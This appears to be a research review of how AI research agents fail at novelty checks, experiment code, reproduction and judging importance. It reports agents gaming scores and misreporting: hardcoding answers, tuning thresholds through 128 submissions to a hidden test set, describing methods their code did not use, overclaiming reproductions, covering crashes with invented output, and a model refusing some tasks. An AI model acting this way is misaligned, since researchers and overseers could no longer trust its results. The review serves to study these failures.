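When GPT-5 finds a paper that seems to solve an Erdős problem, a mathematician can read the paper and usually tell whether it does, because the problem is stated precisely. Machine-learning ideas are vaguer, so two people may disagree about whether an earlier method is the same.

Successful searches also get more attention than failed ones. The ten solutions GPT-5 found are useful no matter how many others it missed, and nobody knows how many of the remaining "open" problems already have published solutions. But a novelty check is wrong if it misses even one decisive paper.

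How much an empty search should change anyone's mind depends on two things: p, the chance that the idea was already published, and r, the chance that the search would find it if it was. The chance that the idea is old even though the search found nothing is:

p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)]

| Chance that the search finds an existing paper | Chance the idea is old after an empty search, if it was 50% before | Chance the idea is old after an empty search, if it was 90% before |
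|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44% | 88% |
| 50% | 33% | 82% |
| 90% | 9% | 47% |

If a search finds half of the relevant prior work, an idea that was probably old before the search is still probably old after the search finds nothing. The benchmarks' recall figures can't be used directly in the first column, because they measure how much of a long list of papers a search finds, while a novelty check may need only one paper from that list. But they give little reason to assume a value of 90%.

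Repeated searches tend to miss the same papers because they use the same index and the same vocabulary. Five queries about "resonance", for example, are not much better than one. If five searches each had an independent 50% chance of finding a paper, all five would miss it only about 3% of the time.

Mathematics gives a rough idea of how often AI results that look new turn out not to be. The mathematician Terence Tao keeps a public wiki of AI contributions to the Erdős problems. *From Solvers to Research* counts 57 problems that AI systems solved with little human help and for which nobody has found comparable earlier work. For another 24, somebody found such work only after the AI solution. If no problem appears in both groups, about 30% of these solutions looked new at first but had a precedent. That share could rise if someone finds earlier work for any of the 57.

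People working on these problems now search for earlier solutions when an AI system appears to have solved one of them. After an AI system solved problem 728, a forum member called KoishiChan, who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, searched for one and found none. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports the search and describes the problem as solved by AI with no earlier solution found "as of the date of this writing", but adds that one could still exist.

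## How does experiment code go wrong?

An original idea still needs an experiment that tests it. In recent audits, more of the agents' failures came from code that ran than from code that didn't run.

### Four ways for code to fail

Suppose an agent wants to know whether a new training method makes an image classifier more accurate. Its code could fail in four ways:

- It crashes. The program looks for the images in the wrong folder and stops.
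- It runs but computes the wrong thing. The training loop never calls the new method, as in the invented paper on struggle-weighted learning.
- It runs correctly but tests a different question. The new method gets twice as many rounds of training as the old one, so the comparison may only show that more training helps.
- It produces the expected answer without doing the experiment. The program prints an accuracy that the agent typed in.

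A crash is the least dangerous of these failures because nobody can mistake it for a result. It is also the easiest to fix, since the error message usually points to the faulty line and a second run shows whether the fix worked. In the other three cases the program finishes normally, and if it prints a favorable number, the agent has little reason to check the code.

Crashes were a large problem in 2024, when five of the twelve experiments in an independent test of the AI Scientist never ran. Engineering faults made up only 7.9% of the 12,712 failures that the AI judge recorded in the August 2026 audit by Fei and colleagues. The most common engineering pattern, which covers unhandled errors and unstable calculations, ranked 26th of the 45 failure patterns.

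The 7.9% is the share of failures that Fei and colleagues class as engineering faults, not the share of runs with faulty code. The category covers seven of their 45 failure patterns, including misread system errors, broken output files and unchecked data. They classify circular tests and code that departs from the stated method elsewhere. If all 45 patterns had been equally common, the seven would have made up about 16% of the failures.

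Some engineering faults also go unnoticed. One agent simulated dormant cells reawakening over a year. A feedback loop in its equations made the values grow out of control, and the agent reported a final burden of about 672 billion in units it called arbitrary. Another agent wrote that healthy cells contain 10 to 100 picomolar of free zinc, but its simulated healthy cell had 0.46 picomolar. It reported that zinc rises as much as 1,300-fold in cancer. With a baseline in the range it had cited, the rise would have been at most about 60-fold.

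### A leak that doubles the score

Data leakage can result from doing two steps in the wrong order. Many methods require normalising the data, which means subtracting the average from each measurement and dividing the result by the standard deviation. The leaky code below normalises the data before separating the training data from the test data.

```
LEAKY
average, spread = measure(all_rows)
rows            = (all_rows - average) / spread
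train, test     = split(rows)

CORRECT
train, test     = split(all_rows)
average, spread = measure(train)
train           = (train - average) / spread
test            = (test - average) / spread
```

In the leaky version, the average includes the test rows. Suppose a simple method predicts that a machine will fail if its normalised temperature is above zero, meaning that it is hotter than average. The four training machines ran at 50, 60, 70 and 80 degrees, averaging 65. The four test machines come from a hotter month, and the average of all eight is 75.

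| Test machine's temperature | Did it fail? | Prediction of the correct code (average 65) | Prediction of the leaky code (average 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | No | Fails | Does not fail |
| 72 | No | Fails | Does not fail |
| 98 | Yes | Fails | Fails |
| 100 | Yes | Fails | Fails |
| Accuracy | | 50% | 100% |

The prediction rule is the same in both columns. The score doubles only because including the test machines raised the average by ten degrees, to a value that happens to separate the good machines from the bad ones. In real use, the method would have to make a prediction for the first machine of a hot month before the other machines' temperatures were known, and it would again predict that every machine fails. If all the temperatures were available in advance, using them could be legitimate, but the paper would have to say so.

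The effect is usually smaller than in this example. With thousands of rows and a random split, the two averages are almost identical, and some methods, such as decision trees, make the same predictions however the data are scaled. Choosing which columns to use can leak far more information from the test set. If a data set has few rows and thousands of columns of random noise, some columns will match the labels by luck. An agent that uses all the rows to pick those columns before splitting the data can score far above chance on the test set.

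A leak can raise or lower a score, but an agent that tries several versions and keeps the best will tend to keep leaks that raise it. Readers of the paper won't see the problem, because "we normalised the data and used a separate test set" is true of both the leaky program and the correct one. Even the controlled tests by Luo and colleagues could have missed a leak this subtle.

Information can also leak through a scoring service. In one of Fei and colleagues' runs, an agent building detectors for network attacks submitted predictions 128 times and kept the decision thresholds that scored best on the hidden test data. The AI judge still marked the run as valid.

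### Working code for the wrong question

In 52.5% of Fei and colleagues' runs, the experiment did not test the stated hypothesis. One task called for a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly an event such as a heart attack happens in two groups. The agent simulated patients and recorded whether each one had heart disease, but not when it developed. It trained several classifiers on these data without trouble, but none could have produced a hazard ratio.

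Experiment code can also compare methods unfairly. One agent compared a decision-tree method with a neural network at forecasting, but gave only the decision trees recent values of the quantity being forecast. Its own analysis showed that the value one hour earlier was the best predictor. The agent reported errors of 5.95% for the decision trees and 48.79% for the neural network, and concluded that neural networks were unnecessary for the task.

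In 69.0% of runs, agents tested a method on data where it was almost certain to succeed, or took some other shortcut. Agents can easily make this mistake when they simulate their own data, because the way they write the simulation may determine the result. One agent built a data set in which text could add very little information, then concluded that adding text doesn't help. It pointed out this problem in its own review but left the conclusion unchanged.

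Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE-Bench*, tested experimental design more directly. They gave agents the question, data and success measure from each of 30 papers about the behaviour of language models, but withheld the experimental design and the conclusion. One question was how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information sits in a long text. The published answer is that accuracy is highest when the information is at the start or end and lowest when it is in the middle.

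A language model split the agent's conclusion and the published one into separate claims and matched them. Precision (P) is the share of the agent's claims that the paper supports, and recall (R) is the share of the paper's claims that the agent found. The final score combines them:

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

If an agent makes four claims and two are right, its precision is 50%. If those two cover two of the paper's five claims, its recall is 40% and its F₁ score is about 44 out of 100. The best agents averaged close to that, with Claude Code scoring 46.7 using Claude Sonnet 4 and Codex scoring 41.9 using GPT-5. OpenHands, an open-source harness, scored 37.9 with GPT-5 and 31.9 with the smaller o4-mini. Most of these runs date from August 2025, so current agents would probably do better.

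The scores also varied widely across the three attempts each agent made at every task. On a question about whether models can detect when they are being tested, Claude Code averaged 66.7 with a standard deviation of 47.1, which is what two perfect attempts and one complete failure would give.

Wang and colleagues traced each wrong or missing claim to the stage where the error began. They used a language model to suggest the cause from the run record, then checked its suggestions.

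| Stage | Examples of errors |
|---|---|
| Planning | Leaving out a necessary control; answering a different question |
| Implementation | Failing to extract the answers from a model's output |
| Execution | Running only a few samples; stopping before the experiment has run |
| Analysis | Overlooking a trend in good data; drawing too broad a conclusion |

All four agents made most of their errors in planning and analysis. The clearest planning failure came when they tested whether GPT-3.5 predicts higher medical costs for patients of some races. The original researchers removed every sign of race from the patients' notes, added back a single label, and compared the predictions. The agents generally added a label to notes that still contained other clues, so they couldn't isolate the label's effect. No agent averaged more than 34.2 on this task, and two scored zero.

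According to Wang and colleagues, no agent recovered the original design. Yet in one conclusion they reprint, an agent reports that it removed the racial cues and varied only the label. It found no significant difference between the groups, though its code could read only 182 of GPT-3.5's 500 answers. The agent may not have done what it reported, or the unreadable answers may have hidden a real effect. Or the published finding may depend on details of the original experiment, in which case a sound experiment would lose marks for not reproducing it.

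The benchmark may also understate coding problems, because Wang and colleagues chose experiments that run within a day on modest hardware. When they tested three of the agents on ten more tasks, from computer vision and the analysis of neural networks, average scores fell to between 13 and 30. On the tasks that needed more computing, implementation and execution replaced planning as the main source of failure.

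### Implementation drift

An agent can plan the right method, struggle to implement it, and replace it with a simpler one, often in several small steps. This is called implementation drift. If the paper still describes the original method, the result is a paper-code mismatch.

In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) describe how this happened in three of their four attempts to produce a machine-learning paper with AI agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro planned the research, and Claude Code wrote and ran the experiments.

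One project was supposed to test training a world model, which predicts what will happen next in an environment, together with a planner, which searches through possible actions. Training was slow, and the AI agent hit a time limit with only 1% of the steps complete. It treated the delay as a bug and rewrote the training script around actor-critic learning, a standard technique that doesn't need such a planner. It justified the change as "vastly more efficient". The new code could finish in time, but it no longer trained a world model and planner together.

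In a second project, the agent had to modify Dreamer, a system that learns by acting in an environment. It made a mistake in the baseline version of Dreamer and kept simplifying the code instead of finding the cause. The plan was already flawed because it assumed that Dreamer could learn from a fixed set of recorded images.

To get long jobs to finish, agents also switched them to a "sample" or "test" mode, which caused failures later. A quick trial on a few examples is good practice, but its output looks just like the full experiment's.

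Neither project led to a paper, because both failed when the team evaluated the results. They show how the code drifts but not whether the agent would have described it honestly. The only attempt that led to a published paper analysed models' responses and needed no training loop. Trehan and Chopra can't say how common drift is, because they made only four attempts and didn't measure it systematically. To try to prevent drift, they had agents test the code before running the full experiment, but they did not measure whether this helped.

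In one of Fei and colleagues' runs, the drift did reach the report. The agent was studying the signals that a planned space observatory, LISA, should detect when a small object spirals into a large black hole. It claimed to use second-order self-force theory, a very demanding way of calculating how the small object's own gravity changes its orbit, and cited a real calculation of this kind. But its code used a short polynomial with coefficients the agent wrote in by hand. The agent then concluded that second-order theory was "strictly mandatory" for LISA, although the effect it reported came from its own coefficients.

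Simplifying a method can also make a good idea look bad. An agent testing a way for robots to grasp objects shrank the images from 4,056 × 3,040 pixels to 64 × 64 and trained for 12 rounds instead of 139. Its version never succeeded in the main test, while the published method succeeds 82% to 91% of the time. The agent disclosed these cuts but still declared a strong form of the hypothesis false.

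Sometimes the original obstacle isn't real. Another agent switched to a weaker image-restoration model after a strong one took 73 seconds for a single step and then hung. It decided that the strong model didn't work on its graphics processor, but the actual problem was that jobs it had killed earlier were still taking up the processor. The agent had written this explanation in its log, but it didn't go back to the better model.

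### Right answers without an experiment

An agent's code can also return the right answer without doing the work. Fei and colleagues describe two such cases, both from tasks with a numerical score.

In the first, the agent had to build a program that learns to solve differential equations from examples. The task's documentation mentioned the exact solution to one of the equations, and the agent submitted a program that returned that formula without reading the training data. The mathematics was correct and the error was close to zero, but the program had learned nothing from the examples.

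The second task was to search for the arrangement of a quantum error-correcting code that produces the fewest errors. The agent's program contained a real search, but by default it skipped the search and returned a stored answer. The evaluation never changed the setting that would have turned the search on. The agent explained this default in a comment in the code, and the stored answer probably came from a real search in an earlier session.

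Fei and colleagues count both runs as invalid. The first case is clearer, because the agent used information that made learning unnecessary. Researchers often save the result of a long calculation, so the second program might have been acceptable if the agent had also supplied the record of the original search. Without that record, the program is no evidence that the search works.

The answers in these cases were good, so comparing them with the correct values would not have revealed the problem. Someone had to trace which part of the code produced the answers. In the failed physics simulations in *PRBench*, by contrast, agents covered up crashes with invented output, and the results were often badly wrong.

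### Can agents reproduce published research?

Reproduction benchmarks test experiment code against a known result. The agent receives a published paper, sometimes with its code and data, and has to obtain the same findings. Success depends heavily on how much of this material the agent receives.

AI agents can now rerun working code fairly easily. In CORE-Bench, agents receive a paper's code and data and must run the code and reproduce the paper's results. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that agents have reached the benchmark's ceiling, and introduces a corrected version and 19 tasks that include new fields such as physics and engineering.

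Rebuilding a method from the paper alone is much harder. PaperBench, from 2025, asks agents to do this for 20 machine-learning papers and gives partial credit under detailed criteria that the papers' authors helped write. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (April 2026) reports that a system called AiScientist averaged 30.5% and 33.7% on PaperBench in two configurations, about ten points more than comparable systems. LMR-Bench, also from 2025, tests whether agents can reproduce language-modelling research on a similar scale.

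The most recent results come from *PAPERBENCHX*, an October 2026 benchmark of 93 tasks from several sciences. GPT-6 Astra earned 59% of the available credit on average, but passed the 90% threshold for full reproduction on only 13 tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 earned 58% and fully reproduced 12 tasks, though it refused about 12% of them. Both models scored about 70% for execution but only a little over 50% for validation. Average scores by field ranged from 34% on radio-frequency filters to 84% in computational materials science.

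*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) reports that agents, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, did worse at replicating more recent papers. It suggests that this is because models have read less about those papers in training, and because recent experiments need more computing, which makes them harder to scale down sensibly.

The clearest evidence of what goes wrong comes from *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether agents could reproduce one preselected result from each of 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference. The best agent at each level of difficulty reproduced 41% of the papers with released code, data and a trained model, 27% of those without a trained model, and 15% of those without code. The four agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B, MiniMax-M2.7 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. The study left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because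 of the cost, so these rates probably understate what the best agents can do.

A language model read the record of each run and gave it one main label.

| What happened | Runs (of 400) |
|---|---|
| Reproduced the result | 72 |
| Ran the right experiment but missed the target number | 76 |
| Never started, could not build the software, or failed before getting a number | 68 |
| Rewrote the method without checking it against the paper's numbers | 63 |
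| Ran the wrong experiment | 46 |
| Measured the wrong released model or file | 38 |
| Copied a number that came with the authors' files | 9 |
| No label | 28 |

More than twice as many runs fall in the four rows from "Rewrote the method" to "Copied a number" as got stuck. The two strongest agents were less likely than the two weakest to rewrite a method without checking it, but they measured the wrong model or file about as often. The agents weren't always to blame for that, because the released settings for seven of the papers differed from those in the papers themselves.

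Unsuccessful runs used only 29% of their computing allowance on average, so a lack of computing doesn't explain the failures. The agents also claimed 128 reproductions in total, but a separate AI judge that examined the logs and outputs confirmed only 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 and had 10 confirmed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19, fewer than the 27 the judge confirmed.

Agents used the paper's own main script in 58 of the 73 confirmed reproductions but in only about half of the failures. When successful agents had to rebuild part of a method, they first checked that part against a number in the paper. Small trial runs made less difference, perhaps because they mainly show that the code doesn't crash.

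The 76 runs in which agents carried out the right experiment but missed the target are harder to interpret. The agents may have made small mistakes, but different random seeds or hardware could also explain the gap, and some of the published numbers may be wrong. Salunkhe and colleagues did not have people repeat the experiments on the same machines, so they can't tell these explanations apart.

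## Can AI systems tell which findings matter?

AI systems are much worse at judging which findings matter than at running experiments, except when someone else has chosen the problem and supplied a way to score the results. The evidence for this is weaker than for wrong numbers or faulty code, because nobody can check a finding's importance against a log file, and most of it comes from expert opinions of AI-written papers and proposals.

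### What judging importance requires

A finding matters if it changes what people in a field believe or do. To recognise one, a researcher has to know what the field already believes, what result would change that, and how much evidence that would take. This is part of research taste, which *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results.

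A correct result changes little if readers could have guessed it. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), AI agents chose their own questions and wrote five papers. Two AI reviewers gave the papers average marks of 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5 for correctness, but only 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. In 19 of the 20 reviews, they judged the main answer partly predictable from the experiment's design. However, AI reviewers may not be the best judges of novelty. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that they focus too much on technical validity and pay less attention to novelty than expert reviewers do.

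The amount of evidence matters most for negative results. Suppose a new method answers 82% of questions correctly and the old one 80%. If a researcher tests each method on its own set of 100 questions, the chance of finding a significant improvement is only about 5%. With 10,000 questions each, it is about 95%. Now suppose the researcher initially thought the new method was equally likely to be this good or no better than the old one. If the test on 100 questions finds no significant improvement, the chance that the new method is better is still 49%. If the test on 10,000 finds none, the chance is 5%. The small test is underpowered, meaning that it would probably miss a real effect, so its failure is only weak evidence that the new method is no better.

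### The shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues call their experiments with two unpublished papers shadow evaluations, because each agent worked on the same question as the original researchers. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the researchers who graded the agents' papers had already spent months on the questions.

For one question, which led to what the team calls the Personas paper, the agent had to find out whether the stable patterns of behaviour that make up a language model's "persona" can be broken down into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The other question was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The agent had to use a distinctive property of models of this kind to design a detector that warns users when new data have made them less accurate.

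Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. Each had six days, including a one-day extension, along with $3,000 of model credit, web access and rented graphics processors. The goal was to produce a paper good enough for NeurIPS.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
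| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

Both reviewers thought the agents' early hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own first ideas. But the agents tended to try their most ambitious idea first, test it on a small or artificial data set, and drop it when the test failed. They repeated this with their next ideas until only the weakest were left.

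The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours. It then argued that no detector of the required kind could beat simpler methods, and made this the main finding of its paper. Viet Nguyen, who led the original study, agreed from experience that the signals the agent tried don't work. But Nguyen called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failures that no such signal exists. The agent also offered a simpler detector, which Nguyen recognised as either a published method or part of another. This detector scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data and 0.60 on real ones, on a standard scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

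The Personas agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration and settled on a method after five. David Africa, who reviewed the paper, couldn't see what problem it solved, since the paper reported that changing a model's weights worked no better than an existing technique. The agent picked the paper's five main traits by hand. It also trained models on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait by counting typical words, which could make its control over the trait look better than it was.

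Africa did find one result important. Earlier research had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in general. The agent trained models on only the style of such answers, and the bad behaviour did not spread. Africa valued this result because it went against what the field expected, although it would have been the obvious outcome without the earlier research.

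The agents' papers cited fewer works than the originals, with 16 instead of 52 for Personas and 36 instead of 69 for TabPFN. The agents' literature reviews had impressed the reviewers, so the agents seem to have found much more than they used. Kirgis and colleagues call the final papers' engagement with the literature shallow.

Both agents also left more than half of their model credit unspent, although the team had encouraged them to use it and they could check the balance at any time. One agent declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its AI reviewer rejected the paper again. The remaining credit could have paid for larger tests of the ideas the agents had dropped, but more computing would not have fixed a badly chosen experiment.

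The AI reviewers that the agents consulted raised many of the same objections as the experts, but they listed the fatal ones alongside many minor ones. The agents treated all the objections as about equally serious, and mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of changing the research.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness, in case Opus 4.8 or OpenClaw had caused the first run's problems. Sol found a real data set to test its detectors on, whereas the first agent had relied mainly on artificial changes. But Sol's experiments were also underpowered, and its paper again made no new contribution. Sol made the opposite budgeting mistake from the first agent, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days. Most of the money was gone by the time it began testing a promising detector on a larger scale.

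The papers were bad but apparently not dishonest. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in the two main runs. Helper agents invented or misrepresented results five times, and the main agent caught every case before the final draft. However, some collaborators argued that settling so early for a negative result was similar to reward hacking.

### Objections to the shadow evaluations

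Two papers are a very small sample, and both are empirical machine-learning studies. They can't show how often agents misjudge importance, or whether agents would do better on more incremental questions.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Africa noted in an aside that the agent had missed the point of the original paper, and so was clearly comparing the two. Some of the organisers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence, and they say this could have affected the design and their reading of the logs.

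Even so, the rejections were probably right. Anyone can check the reasons for them, such as whether six failed signals prove that no signal exists, or whether an agent compared its method with its own reimplementation of a rival method whose code was public. Kirgis and colleagues published the full reviews so that other experts could disagree with them.

A fair standard is harder to define. The original researchers had months and far more computing power, although the agents had to answer only one question from each paper. Before the experiments, the team surveyed 12 collaborators, whose median estimate was a 30% chance that an agent would earn at least a weak acceptance. Two rejections would therefore not greatly surprise even someone who thinks agents sometimes succeed.

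A larger benchmark supports the same conclusion. *Into the Unknown* attributes the agents' failures to checking their own work leniently, backtracking too little from failed approaches, and habitually reducing the scope of the task.

### A community of 936 agents

Ahmad and Schmidgall's *A Society of AI Scientists* has a much larger sample. According to Maier, people in its 35 laboratories chose research topics and supplied hardware and money, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The 936 agents, about two thirds of them running on Claude models, posted their studies to a shared preprint server, an online archive for papers that have not been peer reviewed. Most of the experiments used small language models, so other agents could check the results by running the code.

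The agents were good at checking numbers. In the first laboratory, 20 agents corrected their own claims a total of 32 times, often within hours. Agents also recalculated headline findings from saved output files, and every claim they tested held up. These recalculations did not show whether the experiments behind the files made sense.

AI systems were less reliable at finding a paper's flaws from its text than from its code. In one test, AI referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. When an AI agent acting as editor read the code of three submissions, it found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. In one submission, the program meant to verify answers was looking them up in the answer key.

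The referees had some sense, though an imperfect one, of which problems were serious. A guest editor turned 276 of their criticisms into scripts and ran them on the papers' data. The criticisms that the referees had called major overturned the paper's headline conclusion in 77 of 156 cases (49%), compared with 24 of 120 (20%) for the minor ones.

The researchers had two Gemini models compare 202 papers by AI agents with human preprints from the same months, without showing them the authors' names. On a ten-point scale, the agents' papers scored about two points higher for rigour and for matching claims to evidence, but 0.39 points lower for novelty and 0.30 lower for significance.

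Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reported that the agents' research was more rigorous than humans' but introduced far fewer new concepts. However, according to Maier, the agents' overall advantage came entirely from one laboratory with a structured process for replicating results, and papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from human ones. The scores are also doubtful because the two Gemini models judged from text alone, and in a separate check, all 21 AI judges that read only text failed a simple test involving scrambled papers.

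The researchers found a much larger gap when they compared 125 of the agents' studies on continual learning with 166 human papers on the topic from leading conferences. Continual learning means teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones, and it was the agents' most popular subject.

| What the paper did | Human papers | Agent studies |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting | 90% | 20% |
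| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest baseline | 76% | 11% |

Most of the agents' studies went no further than identifying a problem in a test setting the agent had built. When people and agents asked the same question, only the people turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others could use.

This comparison favours the human papers because conferences, which tend to prefer new methods, had already selected them, while the agents' studies had gone through no similar selection. A careful diagnosis can also matter more than another small improvement on a benchmark. Still, selection would have to be very strong to explain the whole difference between 90% and 20%.

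*NeuriCo* reports a similar conclusion from 180 runs in a weekly research competition that lasted 20 weeks, finding that the agents "execute well, but they cannot judge research quality". This is the developers' qualitative judgment of their own system, but they have little reason to invent such a weakness.

### Ideas before and after someone tries them

Experts can also be wrong about which ideas are promising. In an earlier study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, experts rated AI-written proposals as more novel than human ones, but the study didn't test whether the ideas would work. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had people carry them out.

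Forty-three researchers each tested a randomly assigned idea within a topic they had chosen. Human experts came up with 19 of the ideas, and an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the other 24. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper, without knowing where the idea had come from. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers, also blind. The table shows average scores out of 10.

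| | Human ideas, as proposed | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, as proposed | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas also finished with lower scores, but with only 43 ideas in the study, that final difference could be due to chance. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their apparent advantage, but it doesn't establish that they turned out worse than the human ones.

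A proposal has no results, so reviewers often assumed the method would work. Once they had the results, they also noticed missing baselines, unsuitable metrics and high computing costs. Six of the AI proposals included evaluations by people, such as native speakers of several languages, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Excluding those six proposals did not change the conclusion.

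Si and colleagues found that most scores given before the experiments were only weakly linked to those given afterwards. Among the AI ideas, proposals rated more exciting tended to produce papers rated slightly less exciting. The study is therefore as much a warning about judging proposals as about AI. It covered only new ways of prompting language models, and its AI ideas came from a 2024 model.

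More recently, *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI research proposals with what researchers went on to publish. It gave agents the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computer science, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and scored how well they matched papers from 2026. A score of 100% would mean that the proposals matched the human papers as well as the human papers matched one another. On average, the agents scored about 26% for the works they cited and 18% for their ideas. They agreed with researchers much more often on which problems to study than on how to solve them.

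In a study by Zhong and colleagues, AI research proposals that matched no human paper seem to have been weaker ideas rather than opportunities that people had overlooked. Eleven reviewers rated 192 AI proposals and human papers for expected success without being told which were which. The AI proposals averaged 50 out of 100, compared with 71 for the human papers. The AI proposals that matched no human paper did worst, averaging 47.

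These results have several weaknesses. The reviewers labelled 86% of the AI proposals as AI-written, so the blinding only partly worked. Expected success is a guess, and Si and colleagues' results give good reason to distrust such guesses. Matching other researchers is a poor measure of quality, since Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but received the lowest ratings. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored higher for contribution than the human papers, 64 to 54. Most of the six models were small or cheap, so the strongest current models might do better.

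Training could also improve a model's judgement. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a model trained on citation data to predict which papers will have more impact. Its predictions held up for later papers and unfamiliar fields, and training still improved them when the papers being compared were matched by topic, date, authors and institutions. A second model, trained with the first as its judge, proposed ideas with higher predicted impact than strong language models did. Poor judgement is therefore unlikely to be a permanent limit of AI systems. However, papers attract citations for many reasons besides importance, and an idea that looks good as a proposal may still fail when someone tries it.

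### When the problem and the score are given

AI systems do best on tasks where someone else has decided what matters. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models and human experts eight machine-learning problems, each with a score to improve and 40 hours on one graphics processor. The models and experts only planned experiments and interpreted results, while the same coding agent wrote all the code. If an expert needed 20 hours to reach a score and a model needed 10, the model had a compute multiplier of 2.

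Claude Opus 5.5 planned its experiments more efficiently than the experts, with an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) measured against the best human attempt at each problem. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, also report that agents outperformed human researchers on the open problem of training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. In both cases, the AI systems worked towards a fixed score.

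Jaffe and Sherburn still found the models worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was significant. The strongest human participants first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed, so it had little basis for telling a real improvement from luck.

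The models also did worse when they had to work out for themselves what counted as success. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, that drop could be due to chance. The comparison was also unfair to the model because the experts had worked with the score.

Neither the models nor the experts were very original. An AI judge examined 540 of the models' final submissions and found no newly invented components. The experts' submissions had none either. Most of their work combined existing techniques, so an agent does not need a radical idea to match an expert on problems like these. But *TasteVal* did not test whether the models could choose a problem worth solving.

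### Poor judgement or an order to write a paper?

The agents in the shadow evaluations had to submit a paper and could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues accept that this may have led the TabPFN agent to write up a negative result. Both agents had evidence that their work was below standard when they first declared their papers finished. They reported that their own AI reviewer had rated the papers "Weak Reject", and they listed what they would do with more time.

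Having to write a paper doesn't explain why the agents settled on their conclusions so early, though. The Personas agent stopped exploring with most of its time and money left, even though its instructions told it to explore for longer. Nothing forced the TabPFN agent to make such a sweeping claim, either. It could have reported that six specific signals had failed, which would have been modest but accurate. Its AI reviewer pointed out that six failures do "not establish no advantage".

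That objection is almost the same as Nguyen's, so the models evidently have some of the judgement they need. They seem to use it more readily when reviewing a finished paper than when deciding what to do next.

Ahmad and Schmidgall's study gives some further evidence that the instructions are not the only cause. Its agents earned as much credit for negative results as for positive ones, so they had less reason to exaggerate, but most of their work on continual learning still stopped at diagnosing a problem. However, these agents were also expected to produce studies, and a small diagnosis is a quick way to produce one.

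Kirgis and colleagues disagree about the cause. Some see a lack of creativity, some see poor judgement, and others think the agents became locked into their early conclusions.

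## What in training and instructions produces these errors?

Several causes probably contribute, and the best evidence concerns rewards and instructions. Experiments show that language models' behavior depends on what they have learned about their graders, what the prompt asks for, and what other agents have got away with. Models may also pick up optimism from published papers, a popular and plausible explanation with much less evidence. Most of the experiments measured something simpler than a research paper, such as a broken promise or a rigged programming test, so applying the results to research agents takes some guesswork.

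### Optimism in the training text

Language models learn from text that includes many scientific papers, and papers report successes far more often than failures. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a comparison from psychology in which 96% of 152 standard papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of 71 registered reports, which journals commit to publishing whatever the result.

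Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, estimates this distortion by field using the "null result gap", which is the share of published hypotheses that papers present as successful minus the share that hold up. In psychology, papers present about 92% of hypotheses as successful, but only 36% of findings replicated in a large test, a gap of 56 percentage points. Chauhan puts the gap at about 60 points in drug discovery and 35 in cancer biology.

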